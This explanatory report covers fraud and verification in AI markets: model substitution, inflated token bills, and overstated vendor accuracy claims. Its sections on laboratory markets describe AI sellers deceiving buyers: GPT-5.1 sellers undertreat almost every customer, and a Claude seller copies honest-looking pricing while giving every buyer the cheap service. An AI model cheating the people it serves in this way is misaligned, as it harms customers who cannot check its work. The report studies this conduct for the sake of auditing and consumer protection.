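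Erlei and Meub ran these markets with GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model from November 2025, in all eight roles. They gave the sellers either no objective or one of three: maximize their own payoff, care only about fairness between themselves and the buyer, or maximize the combined payoff.

The first simulations covered 600 one-round markets. Without any rule, buyers avoided every kind of seller except those maximizing the combined payoff, who attracted almost all buyers by charging so little that they lost money. Under the liability rule, all buyers bought.

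Under the verifiability rule, the AI buyers seemed to look at prices and ignore markups. Sellers with no stated objective charged an average of 4 for the cheap service and 7 for the expensive one, which earned them more on the cheap service. A buyer who understood this would have expected a payoff of 1 from buying (a one-half chance of a solution worth 10, minus the price of 4), less than the 1.6 available for staying out, but every buyer bought. Sellers told to maximize their own payoff charged 5 and 9. These prices had equal markups and would have left buyers an average of 3 if the sellers were honest, but every buyer stayed out. Staying out turned out to be prudent because these sellers intended to cheat.

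When the markets lasted 16 rounds, prices fell and most buyers entered. The next table compares the efficiency of these markets with that of the students' markets. Four sellers competed in each market.

| Rule | Can buyers recognize sellers? | Students | GPT-5.1, no objective | GPT-5.1, own payoff | GPT-5.1, combined payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 13% | 47% | 50% | 87% |
| None | Yes | 14% | 78% | 19% | 85% |
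| Verifiability | No | 34% | 9% | 20% | 95% |
| Verifiability | Yes | 46% | 50% | 35% | 84% |

The verifiability rule helped the students in both comparisons. It worsened outcomes for AI agents without an objective, and its effect on self-interested AI agents depended on whether buyers could recognize the sellers. In both of these AI groups, sellers undertreated almost every customer with a large problem. They had no reason to stop, because buyers kept coming back once prices were low enough. Buyers also crowded toward the cheapest seller. A typical active seller in the AI markets served about three of the four buyers, compared with one and a half in the students' markets.

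The comparison isn't exact, because the student sellers earned something when they had no customers and the AI sellers didn't. The results also come from one model and one set of prompts, which included a reminder that sellers had no legal obligation to solve the problem. The large differences between the columns suggest that the wording of the instructions mattered more than any market rule Erlei and Meub tested over 16 rounds.

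### Sellers who publish their objective

If an AI seller's conduct depends so heavily on its instructions, buyers would benefit from knowing them. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025) tested this in one-round markets, with human buyers recruited online in the United States and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 Anthropic model, as the AI seller.

Erlei compared the AI sellers with human sellers, who overcharged in only 15 to 20 percent of their decisions, although doing so would have earned them more. About 30 percent of the human sellers planned to cheat at least one of four customers. With no rule in force, 66 percent of buyers approached a human seller, but only 44 to 50 percent approached an AI seller that was maximizing its own payoff. Group income was 61 percent of the maximum with human sellers and about 38 percent with AI sellers. (Erlei counts what buyers earn by staying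 away, so even a market without any trade would reach 27 percent.) Under the liability rule, group income was about 84 percent of the maximum with both kinds of seller.

One version of the AI seller had records of 300 human buyers' choices in its instructions. Under the verifiability rule, it copied the human habit of setting equal markups, which had been a fairly good sign of honesty in human sellers. This restored buyers' trust, and 67 percent of them approached the AI seller, but it gave all of them the cheap service.

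In the last experiment, human sellers could let the AI set prices and choose services for them, and a large majority did. Every seller made this decision twice under each market rule, once with an AI that had to maximize the seller's own payoff and once with an AI whose objective the seller could choose. Sellers most often chose an objective of maximizing their own payoff or the combined payoff of seller and buyer. Erlei then showed the chosen objectives to some of the 610 buyers and hid them from others.

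When sellers chose the objective and buyers could see it, group income without any other rule reached 74 percent of the maximum. It was 51 or 52 percent when the objective was hidden or when every AI seller had to maximize its own payoff. Once buyers could see the objectives, the share who picked a self-interested AI seller fell from 53 to 11 percent, and the share who picked one that maximized the combined payoff rose from 20 to 58 percent. Erlei estimates the gain from publishing the objectives at about 20 percentage points, compared with about 35 for the liability rule.

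Sellers might not publish their AI's objective voluntarily. Without other rules, they earned the most, 1.9 on average, when their AI was self-interested and buyers couldn't see this. They earned 1.5 when they chose the objective and it was published. The published objectives in the experiment were true because Erlei controlled the prompts. The sellers also didn't know that buyers might see their choice, so they had no reason to choose an objective to impress them. A real vendor would have such a reason, and its customers would need some way to check that the system follows the published objective.

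### How far the results apply to AI vendors

Garages and taxi drivers cheat selectively, judging what they can get away with from a customer's appearance, accent or wrong guesses. An AI vendor writes its billing and routing rules into software that serves millions of customers, and it usually knows little about how well each of them could check the result. If it treats them all alike, one expert who catches it cheating protects everyone else. That protection weakens if the vendor can tell experts from novices, for instance because large firms buy through separate contracts.

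The same uniformity removes a safeguard that was important in the experiments, the many sellers who were honest without being forced to be. A taxi passenger in Athens had a good chance of getting an honest driver, and a dishonest one could overcharge him for only one ride. When a handful of vendors serve most of the market, one company's decision affects all of its customers, and an overcharge too small for anyone to complain about can add up to a large sum.

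Records should make deliberate fraud riskier for an AI vendor than for a mechanic. A mechanic who bills for a filter he didn't replace leaves little evidence once the car has gone. A vendor that secretly served a cheaper model would need engineers to set it up, and would normally leave evidence in its code and server logs. An employee could report the fraud, and a court or an auditor with access could confirm it. But records don't help against a vendor that never ran the test that would have disproved its claim.

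Undercover testing also takes far less time and labor for AI. In the first round of the laptop experiment, seven undercover customers made 119 visits over about nine months. A tester with an ordinary customer account can send an AI vendor thousands of requests in a day. The testers still need to know the right answer, which the economists knew because they had broken the laptops themselves. Knowing the right answer is fairly easy for arithmetic or for old cases with known outcomes, but much harder for open-ended advice.

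Three of the findings seem likely to apply to the sale of AI systems with little change. Price competition alone probably won't make AI vendors honest about qualities that customers can't observe, because it didn't make sellers honest in the experimental markets with students or with AI agents. An employee who uses an AI system on the company's account, like the insured customer, has little reason to question a long bill. And an AI agent that chooses a firm's suppliers may not notice when a low price gives a supplier a reason to cheat, although newer models may be better at this than GPT-5.1 was.

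Liability was the most effective rule in every experiment that included it, but it is harder to apply to AI markets. Outside the laboratory no software enforces it, so a customer who gets a wrong answer from an AI system has to notice the error and then prove it. Verifiability had less effect in the laboratory but is easier for customers to use, since proving which model ran doesn't require anyone to judge whether its answer was good. The students' results suggest that such proof helps most where customers can also compare vendors and remember how each one treated them.

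## Billing for work the buyer cannot see: substituted models and token counts

AI vendors bill customers according to the model name and token count that the vendors themselves report. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sorts the possible abuses into downgraded quality and inflated quantity. The table matches these abuses to the three frauds of the standard model. If a vendor substitutes a cheaper model that still answers correctly, the fraud is overcharging rather than undertreatment.

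| Fraud | Form on an AI service | What outside tests have found | What remains unmeasured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undertreatment | A cheaper model answers | Replies from many resellers match a different model | Whether developers do this on their own services |
| Overtreatment | Answers or hidden reasoning run longer than needed | Signs of lengthened answers at some third-party services | Whether hidden reasoning is longer than needed |
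| Overcharging | The bill exceeds what the vendor supplied | Two of ten gateways billed above their published prices | Whether counts of hidden tokens are true |

Almost all the evidence is about middlemen, either gateways, which give customers one account for many developers' models, or unofficial resellers. Researchers audit these middlemen by comparing their service with the developer's own, so the results can't show whether the developers themselves are honest.

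### Unofficial resellers

*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examines services that resell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 without documenting where they get it. Many customers live in countries where the developers don't sell access. The researchers found that 187 academic papers had used 17 of these services, and that peer-reviewed conferences or journals had accepted 116 of those papers. Individuals who gave no clear identity ran 15 of the 17 services, and four services had closed by the time the researchers wrote up their results.

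The researchers tested eight models at each of three resellers, for a total of 24 endpoints, where an endpoint is one model offered by one service. Their main tool was fingerprinting, in which a tester sends a fixed set of questions and looks for the known model whose answers are most similar. At 11 of the 24 endpoints, or 45.83 percent, the closest match was not the advertised model. When the researchers tried the method on six endpoints whose true models they knew, it wrongly flagged endpoints serving the advertised model 3 percent of the time and missed 5 percent of substitutions. At that false-alarm rate, 24 endpoints that all served the advertised model would produce fewer than one false alarm on average.

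Some of the mismatches look profitable for the seller. Two resellers' GPT-5 endpoints gave replies that resembled those of GLM-4-9B, a small open model, and one charged the official GPT-5 price. But in four of the 11 failures, the closest match was a larger or newer model than the one advertised. For example, replies sold as GPT-5 mini most closely matched the full GPT-5. A seller trying to cut costs would have little reason to substitute a larger or newer model, so some mismatches probably result from careless routing or confusion between closely related models.

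A failed fingerprint check does not prove that anyone meant to cheat. Zhang and colleagues call a mismatch between the advertised name and the fingerprint a "deceptive model claim", but they say the term does not establish the operator's intent. A reseller may have bought its access from a supplier that substituted the model. The endpoint results cover three unofficial resellers, and the researchers do not extend them to the other 14.

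Quality fell most at endpoints that passed the fingerprint check. On MedQA, which uses questions from the United States medical licensing exam, Gemini 2.5 Flash got 83.82 percent right through Google's own service and about 37 percent through each of the three resellers. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers served the real model with its reasoning switched off or cut back to save money. This would be undertreatment even though the model was correctly labeled, and proof of which model ran would not reveal it. The three resellers' scores were within one percentage point of each other, which suggests a shared setting or supplier, but the audit could not establish the cause.

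Across the 24 endpoints, the reseller's price relative to the official price did not predict how much accuracy the buyer lost, though a sample this small could easily miss a modest relationship.

### Commercial gateways

Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, tested ten commercial gateways. They trained software to recognize each model from features of its replies, such as the number of reasoning steps and whether the final answer was right. When they requested GPT-5 from OpenAI's own service, the software attributed 97 percent of the replies to GPT-5. Across the nine gateways that offered GPT-5, that share ranged from 13 to 97 percent. It was at least 89 percent at five gateways and below half at three.

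A share in the middle of that range could mean the gateway sends only some requests to another model. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) calls this dilution, as opposed to substitution of every reply, and notes that either can result from misconfiguration, cost control or misrepresentation.

Lin and colleagues also checked the bills for GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. Eight gateways charged exactly what their published prices and reported token counts implied. The other two charged 7.6 and 62.8 percent more. This check takes the reported token counts as given. One of the eight gateways reported about 365,000 output tokens for a set of requests that used about 201,000 on OpenAI's own service. Its bill was correct for that count, but the check can't distinguish longer answers from a wrong count.

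### Answers that run too long

A vendor can also serve the right model, count every token correctly and still raise the bill by making the model write more. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The More It Says, the More You Pay*, tested for this at 15 third-party services that advertised OpenAI models. Their test relies on the observation that a model already told to write at length adds little when asked for more. They sent each service 20 multiple-choice questions twice, once unchanged and once with a prompt for a longer answer, and flagged services whose answers grew unusually little.

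They flagged seven of the 15, which is suggestive but not strong evidence. Six of the seven only just reached the score that triggers a flag. In trials on four open models, the false-alarm rate averaged below 2 percent and reached 7.3 percent at worst, but none of them was an OpenAI model. A vendor that tells its model to be thorough because customers like thorough answers could also fail the test. Chen and colleagues would count that as inflation if the vendor didn't disclose it, but they accept that a flag cannot prove deliberate manipulation.

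The test covers only text the customer can see. Vendors have a motive to let models reason for longer than a task needs, as the earlier example from Artola Velasco and colleagues showed, but there seems to be no public measurement of how often they do.

### Comparing answers with a trusted copy

A buyer can test for substitution without the vendor's help by asking whether the vendor's answers and those of a trusted copy come from the same distribution. Single answers won't do, because a language model picks its words partly at random and may answer the same question differently each time. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, examine a method called model equality testing, which works roughly like this:

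1. The buyer sends a set of prompts to the vendor and collects the answers.
2. The buyer sends the same prompts to a trusted copy of the model, with the same settings.
3. The buyer measures how similar the answers are within each set and between the two sets. One simple measure of similarity, S, is the average number of positions at which two answers have the same token.
4. The buyer computes D = S(vendor, vendor) + S(copy, copy) − 2 × S(vendor, copy), which should be close to zero if the same model wrote both sets.
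5. The buyer shuffles the two sets together many times, splits them at random and recomputes D. If fewer than 5 percent of the shuffles give a D as large as the real one, the buyer concludes that the sets differ.

Suppose two answers from the vendor agree at 12 positions on average, as do two answers from the copy, but an answer from the vendor and one from the copy agree at only 9. Then D is 12 + 12 − (2 × 9), or 6. Whether 6 is large depends on how much the answers vary, which the shuffling shows.

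The method is poor at detecting small changes. Vendors can save money by quantizing a model, which means storing its numbers less precisely. For the smaller models that Cai and colleagues tried, the test detected quantization less than 20 percent of the time. They also trained text classifiers on thousands of answers from original and quantized models, but the classifiers did no better than chance at telling them apart. Such a subtle difference probably matters little to most buyers, although a quantized model could still differ in rare but important cases. Asking the model for its name is even less useful. At best, the models identified their family, and a hidden instruction from the vendor could often change the answer.

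The need for a trusted copy also limits which sellers a buyer can test. Anyone with suitable hardware can run an open model, whose developer has published its weights (the numbers that define it). For a closed model, the only reference is the developer's own service, so a buyer can use it to check resellers but not the developer itself.

### Why honest vendors set off false alarms

Two honest vendors serving the same model can produce noticeably different text because they choose different settings. Each vendor decides how much randomness to allow (a setting called temperature), whether to exclude unlikely words, how strongly to discourage repetition and whether to add its own standing instructions. Vendors seldom document these choices. A test that compares a vendor's output with that of one reference setup may therefore wrongly flag a difference in settings as a different model. A test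 tolerant enough to accept all these settings may be unable to detect a substituted model.

Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, a paper from October 2026, address this by separating changes that affect every answer from changes that affect only some. An honest setting shifts the whole batch, whereas a vendor that diverts one request in ten leaves a few odd answers among many normal ones. The tester first runs the advertised model on each answer and calculates how surprising that model finds the text:

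z = (actual surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation

Surprise is a sum over tokens, and unlikely tokens add more to it. The tester then finds the single temperature at which the scores for the whole batch center on zero. This corrects for most of the effect of the settings an honest vendor might use. Next, the tester counts the answers that still score above 3. The tester has already simulated 16 to 19 plausible setups, and the vendor fails if the count is higher than an honest vendor would normally produce under any of them.

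Mei and colleagues tried the method on 26 endpoints that they classed as honest, all serving one of two open models, Qwen3.8-27B or Gemma-4-31B-it. With 200 requests per audit, the false-alarm rate was 6.9 percent at the worst endpoint and far lower at most of the others. A customer who audited the worst endpoint every month would still expect nearly one false alarm a year. The researchers classed the endpoints by their documentation and a short test of their settings, without seeing the servers, so the low rates are also mild evidence that these vendors were serving what they advertised.

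To test detection, the researchers mixed answers from other models into genuine ones. When a tenth of the answers came from a substitute, an audit of 200 requests detected it at least 69 percent of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of substitute and request type. After the researchers adjusted two older tests, including model equality testing, to tolerate the same settings an honest vendor might use, those tests detected none of the 10 percent substitutions they faced. An audit cost less than 16 cents in vendor charges and took two to eight minutes on one graphics processor.

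The method can miss a substitute that is closely related to the advertised model. In one setting, it missed Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release of the Qwen model, at least 93 percent of the time, even when that model wrote a quarter of the answers and the tester sent 400 requests. The method can also raise false alarms outside the simulated setups. It flagged one vendor, which openly adds its own instructions to every request, in 79 to 99 percent of audits. The method doesn't work for closed models such as GPT-5, because the tester has to run the advertised model.

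### Proof from the hardware

Hardware attestation gives the customer a signed statement from the machine that ran the model, so the customer doesn't have to infer which model it was from the text. Some processors can run software in a sealed area, called a trusted execution environment, that the machine's owner cannot secretly alter. The processor computes a short code, called a hash, from the software and weights loaded there and signs it with a key built in by the chip's manufacturer. The customer, or the customer's software, checks the signature and compares the hash with the one for the advertised model. Any change to the weights changes the hash, so attestation would expose even the quantized models that text comparisons miss.

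To offer attestation, a vendor must use processors that support it, keep the whole process of answering inside the sealed area, tie each reply to the signed statement, publish the hash and accept some loss of speed. Anyone can compute an open model's hash from its public weights, but a closed model's hash shows only that the same file is running as before, so somebody with access has to confirm that the file is the advertised model. The customer must also trust the chip's manufacturer. Even then, the customer would not detect a cut to the reasoning budget, which Zhang and colleagues suspect resellers of making, unless the signed statement also covered the settings.

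Cai and colleagues consider attestation a promising way to provide proof but stress that it depends on vendors adopting it. Vendors could also provide a cryptographic proof that they ran a particular computation, but producing such proofs for large models still takes a great deal of computing power.

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution*, propose a less demanding method that uses the short summaries of a model's reasoning that many vendors show customers. An auditor registers each model in advance and trains a small add-on that makes the model's summaries favor a secret set of words. The auditor can later check a summary for that pattern without access to the vendor's servers. The vendor still has to cooperate at the start, and a genuine summary doesn't prove that the same model wrote the answer beside it.

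### Why payment per token rewards a false count

Even a customer who knows which model ran has reason to doubt the token count, because the same text can be split into tokens in more than one way. Artola Velasco and colleagues give the example of a model that answers "Damascus" in two tokens, "Dam" and "ascus". The vendor could report four, "Da", "ma", "s" and "cus", and the customer would see the same word but pay twice as much.

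Competition can give vendors more reason to overstate token counts. A vendor that charges 10 percent less per token than its rival but reports 11 percent more tokens collects about the same amount for the same answer, while appearing cheaper. Artola Velasco and colleagues found that requiring vendors to reveal more about how the model chose each token would make false counts harder to hide, but vendors would still gain from reporting them.

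Charging per character removes the vendor's incentive to misreport how a text was split into tokens, and customers can count characters themselves. If two ways of splitting a text had different prices, the vendor would gain by reporting the more expensive one, so a scheme that removes this incentive must give every split the same price. One possible split is into single characters, so in any such scheme that adds up a price for each token, the price of a text must equal the sum of the prices of its characters.

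To convert its prices, a vendor multiplies the price per token by the average number of tokens per character. Suppose it charges $10 per million tokens, its answers average four characters per token, and each million tokens costs it $8 to produce. The new price is $10 × 0.25, or $2.50 per million characters. The table shows the bill for 1,000 answers of 6,000 characters each:

| Case | Tokens produced | Tokens reported | Bill per token | Bill per character | Vendor's cost |
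|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest count | 1.5 million | 1.5 million | $15.00 | $15.00 | $12.00 |
| Count inflated by a tenth | 1.5 million | 1.65 million | $16.50 | $15.00 | $12.00 |
| Honest count, two characters per token | 3 million | 3 million | $30.00 | $15.00 | $24.00 |

Inflating the token count by a tenth raises the vendor's profit by half, from $3.00 to $4.50, under payment per token, but adds nothing under payment per character. However, some text, often in languages other than English, needs more tokens for the same number of characters, so a vendor paid per character can lose money on an honest job, as in the last row, where it loses $9. Such losses were uncommon in the experiments of Artola Velasco and colleagues. With a small Llama model and an average margin of 20 percent, 92.4 percent of answers were still profitable.

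A vendor paid per character can still profit by making the model wordier, so the change stops overcharging and leaves overtreatment alone.

### Counting tokens that nobody shows the customer

Payment per character also depends on the customer seeing the text, and with reasoning models most of the billed text is hidden. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reproduces the record of one request to OpenAI's o4-mini, which lists 2,950 output tokens, 2,624 of them hidden reasoning. The position paper by Sun and colleagues reports that four OpenAI models averaged between 25 and 46 reasoning tokens per answer token. At 25 to one, the customer sees about 4 percent of the billed output. A vendor could charge only for visible characters, but it would then save money by cutting the reasoning short.

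Vendors have reasons to hide their models' reasoning, since competitors could use it to train rival models. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to check the token count without publishing the text. In *CoIn*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) designed a system to check both the number of hidden tokens and their relevance to the answer. The vendor turns each token, and the passage around it, into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then sends an outside auditor a single code computed from all the lists, so it cannot change them later without altering the code. The auditor checks the count by sampling some of the lists, and looks for filler by measuring how closely they relate to each other and to the answer.

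CoIn detected up to 94.7 percent of cases in tests on token counts that the researchers had inflated themselves. It detected 40.1 percent when only a tenth of the tokens were fake.

PALACE, a system built by Wang and colleagues, is meant to check whether the reported count is plausible. It estimates how many hidden tokens a question and its answer should have required, and flags bills that are far from the estimate. It needs no access to the reasoning during the audit, but the vendor must first supply sample questions with their full reasoning to train it. Wang and colleagues count an estimate as correct if it is within a third of the true number. In one of their tests, 64 percent of PALACE's estimates were correct, compared with less than half for simpler methods. Errors may partly cancel over many requests, but an estimate this rough can't settle a dispute about a 10 percent overcharge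 on a single bill.

An auditor with access to the model can, in principle, do better. *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a statistical test that reliably flagged false counts after about 70 queries. But Hoque, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Token Inflation* that token audits fail when the vendor controls the evidence. They recommend attestation, cryptographic proof or having a third party rerun the request. Anyone with the right hardware can rerun a request on an open model, though the second count may differ because of randomness. For a closed model, all three remedies need the developer's cooperation.

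Customers who can't verify token counts can still compare what different vendors charge in total for completing the same task, however each vendor counts tokens. This works only if they can tell whether the task was done equally well. A spending limit also caps the loss from overbilling, but it doesn't show whether any occurred.

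## Advertised accuracy, independent tests and what a buyer's own trial can show

Buyers can meaningfully compare what vendors charge for a finished task only if they can judge the work, and many have little evidence of its quality except the vendor's own accuracy figure. Outside testers have checked a number of these figures and found some badly wrong and at least one fairly accurate. A few advertised failure rates are so low that hardly any buyer could afford the testing needed to check them.

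### Legal research tools

LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which run the leading legal databases in the United States, sell AI research tools to lawyers. The tools search a database for relevant documents and pass them to a language model along with the lawyer's question. Vendors promoted this technique as a cure for hallucination, the tendency of language models to make things up. In February 2024, a Thomson Reuters executive said the technique "dramatically reduces hallucinations to nearly zero", and some marketing included promises of "hallucination-free" citations.

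In the spring of 2024, Magesh, Surani and colleagues tested three of these tools on 202 legal questions for *Hallucination-Free?* (2025). They registered the questions publicly in advance, so they couldn't choose them to suit the results, and graded every answer by hand. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained false information or wrongly claimed that a source supported a statement. LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI hallucinated on about 17 percent of the questions, as did Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI. Thomson Reuters's other tool, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, hallucinated on 33 percent. Lexis+ AI performed best, answering 65 percent of the questions accurately.

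Part of the gap may exist because vendors often left "hallucination" undefined. A vendor that promises hallucination-free citations may mean only that every cited case exists. Many of the errors were subtler than an invented case. Westlaw's tool cited a real Supreme Court decision for the opposite of what the court had held. It also described Nebraska's highest court as having reversed the US Supreme Court, which is legally impossible. A lawyer who checked only that the cases existed would have missed both errors.

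Magesh and colleagues wrote some questions to probe known weaknesses, such as overturned cases and false premises, so these percentages don't measure the error rate in a typical law office. But the tools were most accurate on the false-premise questions, and they also hallucinated on ordinary questions taken from bar exam practice. All three tools hallucinated less than GPT-4, the general-purpose model used for comparison, but the improvement was smaller than the vendors had advertised.

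A newer test had more favorable results for AI but did not include these products. LawSites' *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) describes an October 2025 study by the testing company Vals AI, in which AI tools matched or exceeded lawyers' accuracy on legal research. The study put 200 questions to ChatGPT and three specialist tools, but Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* points out that the market leaders were missing. LexisNexis took part in an earlier Vals study but withdrew from the published sections, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Publishes Results of First Legal AI Benchmark Study* (2025).

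### Two detectors of AI-written text

Workado sold software meant to tell whether a person or an AI system had written a text, and claimed it was more than 98 percent accurate. *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI* (2025), a US Federal Trade Commission notice about its settlement with the company, puts the software's accuracy at around 53 percent on non-academic text written by AI. The notice gives no sample size, but chance can hardly explain a gap of 45 percentage points, because even a test of 50 passages would have a margin of error of only about 14 points.

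Pangram, a rival detector, has done much better in outside tests. It advertises that it mistakes human writing for AI writing (a false positive) once in 10,000 texts. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) tested it on 1,992 passages that people had written before 2020, and on matching passages from each of four AI models. Pangram wrongly flagged none of the novel excerpts or résumés and 1 in 200 of the Amazon reviews. It missed at most 2 percent of the AI passages from any model in any genre. An older open-source detector wrongly flagged 31 to 78 percent of human passages, depending on the genre.

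The research group Epoch AI tested newer versions in June 2026. Pangram flagged none of the 495 human passages as AI-written and caught all 297 AI passages written from a simple prompt. When the AI models were given five samples of an author's work and told to imitate the style, Pangram missed 10 percent of their passages overall and 25 percent of the scientific ones.

Both tests were therefore consistent with Pangram's claim, but neither was large enough to confirm a rate as low as 1 in 10,000. The claim also covers only one kind of error, and a journal editor looking for AI-written papers would care at least as much about the imitations that Pangram missed.

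Customers can also misread an accurate false-positive rate. The chance that a flagged text is human depends partly on how much of the material is AI-written. *Scanning for Pangram errors*, a blog post by veryfineprint, who organizes a romance-book community, overlooks this and takes a false-positive rate of 1 in 10,000 to mean that a flagged text has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being human. Suppose that 100 out of 10,000 manuscripts are AI-written and the detector catches 90 of them. It will also flag about one of the 9,900 human manuscripts, so about 1 in 91 flagged authors is innocent. If only ten manuscripts were AI-written, about 1 in 10 flagged authors would be innocent.

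### Medical notes

Pieces Technologies sells software that drafts clinical summaries for hospitals. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*, the company advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000. The Texas attorney general alleged that this and a similar figure were probably inaccurate. Healthcare Dive reported that the company denied wrongdoing and stood by its error rate.

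The company had generated more than 5.4 million summaries for its hospital clients. At the advertised rate, no more than about 54 of them would contain a severe hallucination. But the number of summaries is not evidence of a low error rate unless someone has checked enough of them against the patients' records.

The Canadian province of Ontario ran a trial of its own before approving AI scribes, which turn a recorded conversation between doctor and patient into clinical notes. Evaluators played simulated conversations to 20 systems. Canadian HR Reporter's *AI systems for Ontario doctors hallucinate* gives the results:

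| Problem in the notes | Systems affected, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Fabricated information, such as a referral nobody had made | 9 |
| A different drug from the one the doctor prescribed | 12 |
| Missing mental-health details in at least one test | 17 |
| Missing mental-health details in both tests | 6 |

Even two tests per system were enough to reveal common errors. If each system recorded the wrong drug in 1 percent of consultations, two consultations would expose the error about 2 percent of the time, and evaluators would expect to see it in fewer than one of the 20 systems. They saw it in 12, so the error can't have been rare unless the test conversations were much harder than normal ones.

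Doctors interviewed by JMIR, a medical publisher, said that AI scribes are accurate when a physician reviews the notes. Their view is compatible with the trial because they were describing the software combined with a careful reader. The C.D. Howe Institute (2026), a Canadian think tank, adds that the results apply to tools in use through the summer of 2025.

### How a true score can mislead

A vendor can publish a genuine test result and still give buyers the wrong impression, most simply by running many tests and publishing only the best result. Suppose a system answers 70 percent of questions correctly in the long run, and the vendor tests it on ten different sets of 100 questions. On average, the best of the ten scores will be about 77 percent by luck alone. Withdrawing from an outside test after seeing a disappointing result has the same effect, although companies may also withdraw for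 other reasons.

A model may also have seen the questions, or the answers, during training. This was one reason OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks it had published in August 2024, which many developers used to compare their models. Each task is a real problem from an open-source project, and automated tests check whether the model's solution works. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that every leading model it checked could reproduce the original solution or exact details of the problem for some tasks.

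OpenAI also found errors that lower scores. It audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved reliably, and 59.4 percent of them had flaws that made them extremely difficult or impossible. For example, some tests required a function with a particular name that the task description never mentioned. The flawed tasks make up about 16 percent of the full set, so a model that had never seen the answers could hardly score above 84 percent. The best published score was already 80.9 percent. Near that ceiling, a higher score may reflect better memory of the answers rather than better programming. Epoch AI's page of *SWE-bench Verified* results is now labelled "Flawed".

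Accurate scores can also mislead if the test tasks differ from the buyer's. The FTC alleged that Workado's model could classify only academic writing effectively, while its customers mostly submitted marketing text. The Office of the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) criticizes a vendor's test report on facial recognition software for verifying identity because the sample was too small and did not reflect the diversity of Ontario's population. Some groups might therefore face more rejections than the report suggested. The law firm Reed Smith warns that developers often test a product on a narrow set of objectives and then make broad claims about it.

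Scores also depend on how many attempts the system gets. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, arranged in groups of four similar questions. The five best models got 96 to 98 percent right on a single try. They scored 100 percent when one success in several tries was enough, but averaged 85.8 percent when they had to be right every time, across repeated tries and similar questions.

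A vendor could truthfully advertise any of these numbers. A person who can recognize a good answer and retry after a bad one gets something close to the highest. The lowest is more relevant to a company that lets the system work unattended, because even a small error rate makes a mistake likely over many tasks. If errors are independent, a system that is right 97 percent of the time completes 100 tasks in a row without an error only about 5 percent of the time. The study doesn't measure error rates in everyday use, since Kelly and colleagues built it from questions that at least one model had already got wrong.

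Researchers can also make a product look better by choosing the best settings for it. Jabarian and Imas gave each detector a separate cutoff score for each genre, and picked the cutoffs that worked best on the test passages themselves. Pangram's cutoffs ranged from 0.002 for restaurant reviews to 1 for novels. Epoch AI used each detector's default setting, which is closer to what a customer would see.

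### How many cases a trial needs

A buyer can avoid most of these problems by testing a product on its own past work, as Reed Smith recommends, preferably with several vendors at once. Such a test needs fairly few cases to measure average performance. If a system is right about 95 percent of the time, roughly 460 cases are enough to estimate that figure to within 2 percentage points.

Rare failures require far larger trials. If a buyer tests *n* cases and the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of finding no failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A buyer who finds no failures can therefore treat 3/*n* as a 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate, since any higher rate would produce a clean trial less than 5 percent of the time.

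The table shows how many clean cases different claims require, assuming an expert takes five minutes to judge each case and costs $60 an hour.

| Advertised failure rate | Clean cases needed | Hours of judging | Cost of judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 25 | $1,500 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 250 | $15,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 2,500 | $150,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 25,000 | $1.5 million |

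The last row, which corresponds to the Pieces claim, represents more than 12 years of full-time work for one person. Pangram claims a false positive rate of 1 in 10,000. Epoch AI found no false positives in 495 passages, which shows only that the rate is probably below about 0.6 percent, or 60 times the advertised rate. The organizer of the romance-book community ran more than 2 million words through Pangram to look for false positives. That is about 4,000 passages of 500 words each, so even finding none would only have shown that the rate was probably below 1 in 1,300.

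Even a truthfully advertised product will often fail such a trial. A product with a true failure rate of 1 in 100,000 would average three failures in 300,000 cases and have only a 5 percent chance of having none. If its true failure rate were a tenth of the advertised rate, it would still have at least one failure in about a quarter of such trials.

Exposing a large exaggeration costs much less than confirming a true claim. If a vendor advertises a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 but the real rate is 1 in 1,000, a trial of 3,000 cases has a 95 percent chance of turning up at least one failure. If the advertised rate were true, the chance would be 3 percent. That trial would cost the buyer about $15,000, while confirming a true claim would cost 100 times as much.

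These calculations assume that the reviewers make no mistakes. If they notice only half of the failures, the upper bound doubles to 6/*n*. If they wrongly report a failure in one case out of 1,000, a trial of 300,000 cases will produce about 300 false reports, far more than the few real failures. Experts disagree about difficult material. When Magesh and colleagues had another person regrade 48 legal answers, the two grades matched in 85.4 percent of cases.

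A buyer can reduce the cost of a trial by using checks its staff already do. A hospital whose doctors correct every AI-drafted note could record the corrections and collect thousands of reviewed notes in a few months. But busy doctors may approve notes without reading them closely, so the hospital would need a second reviewer to check at least a sample.

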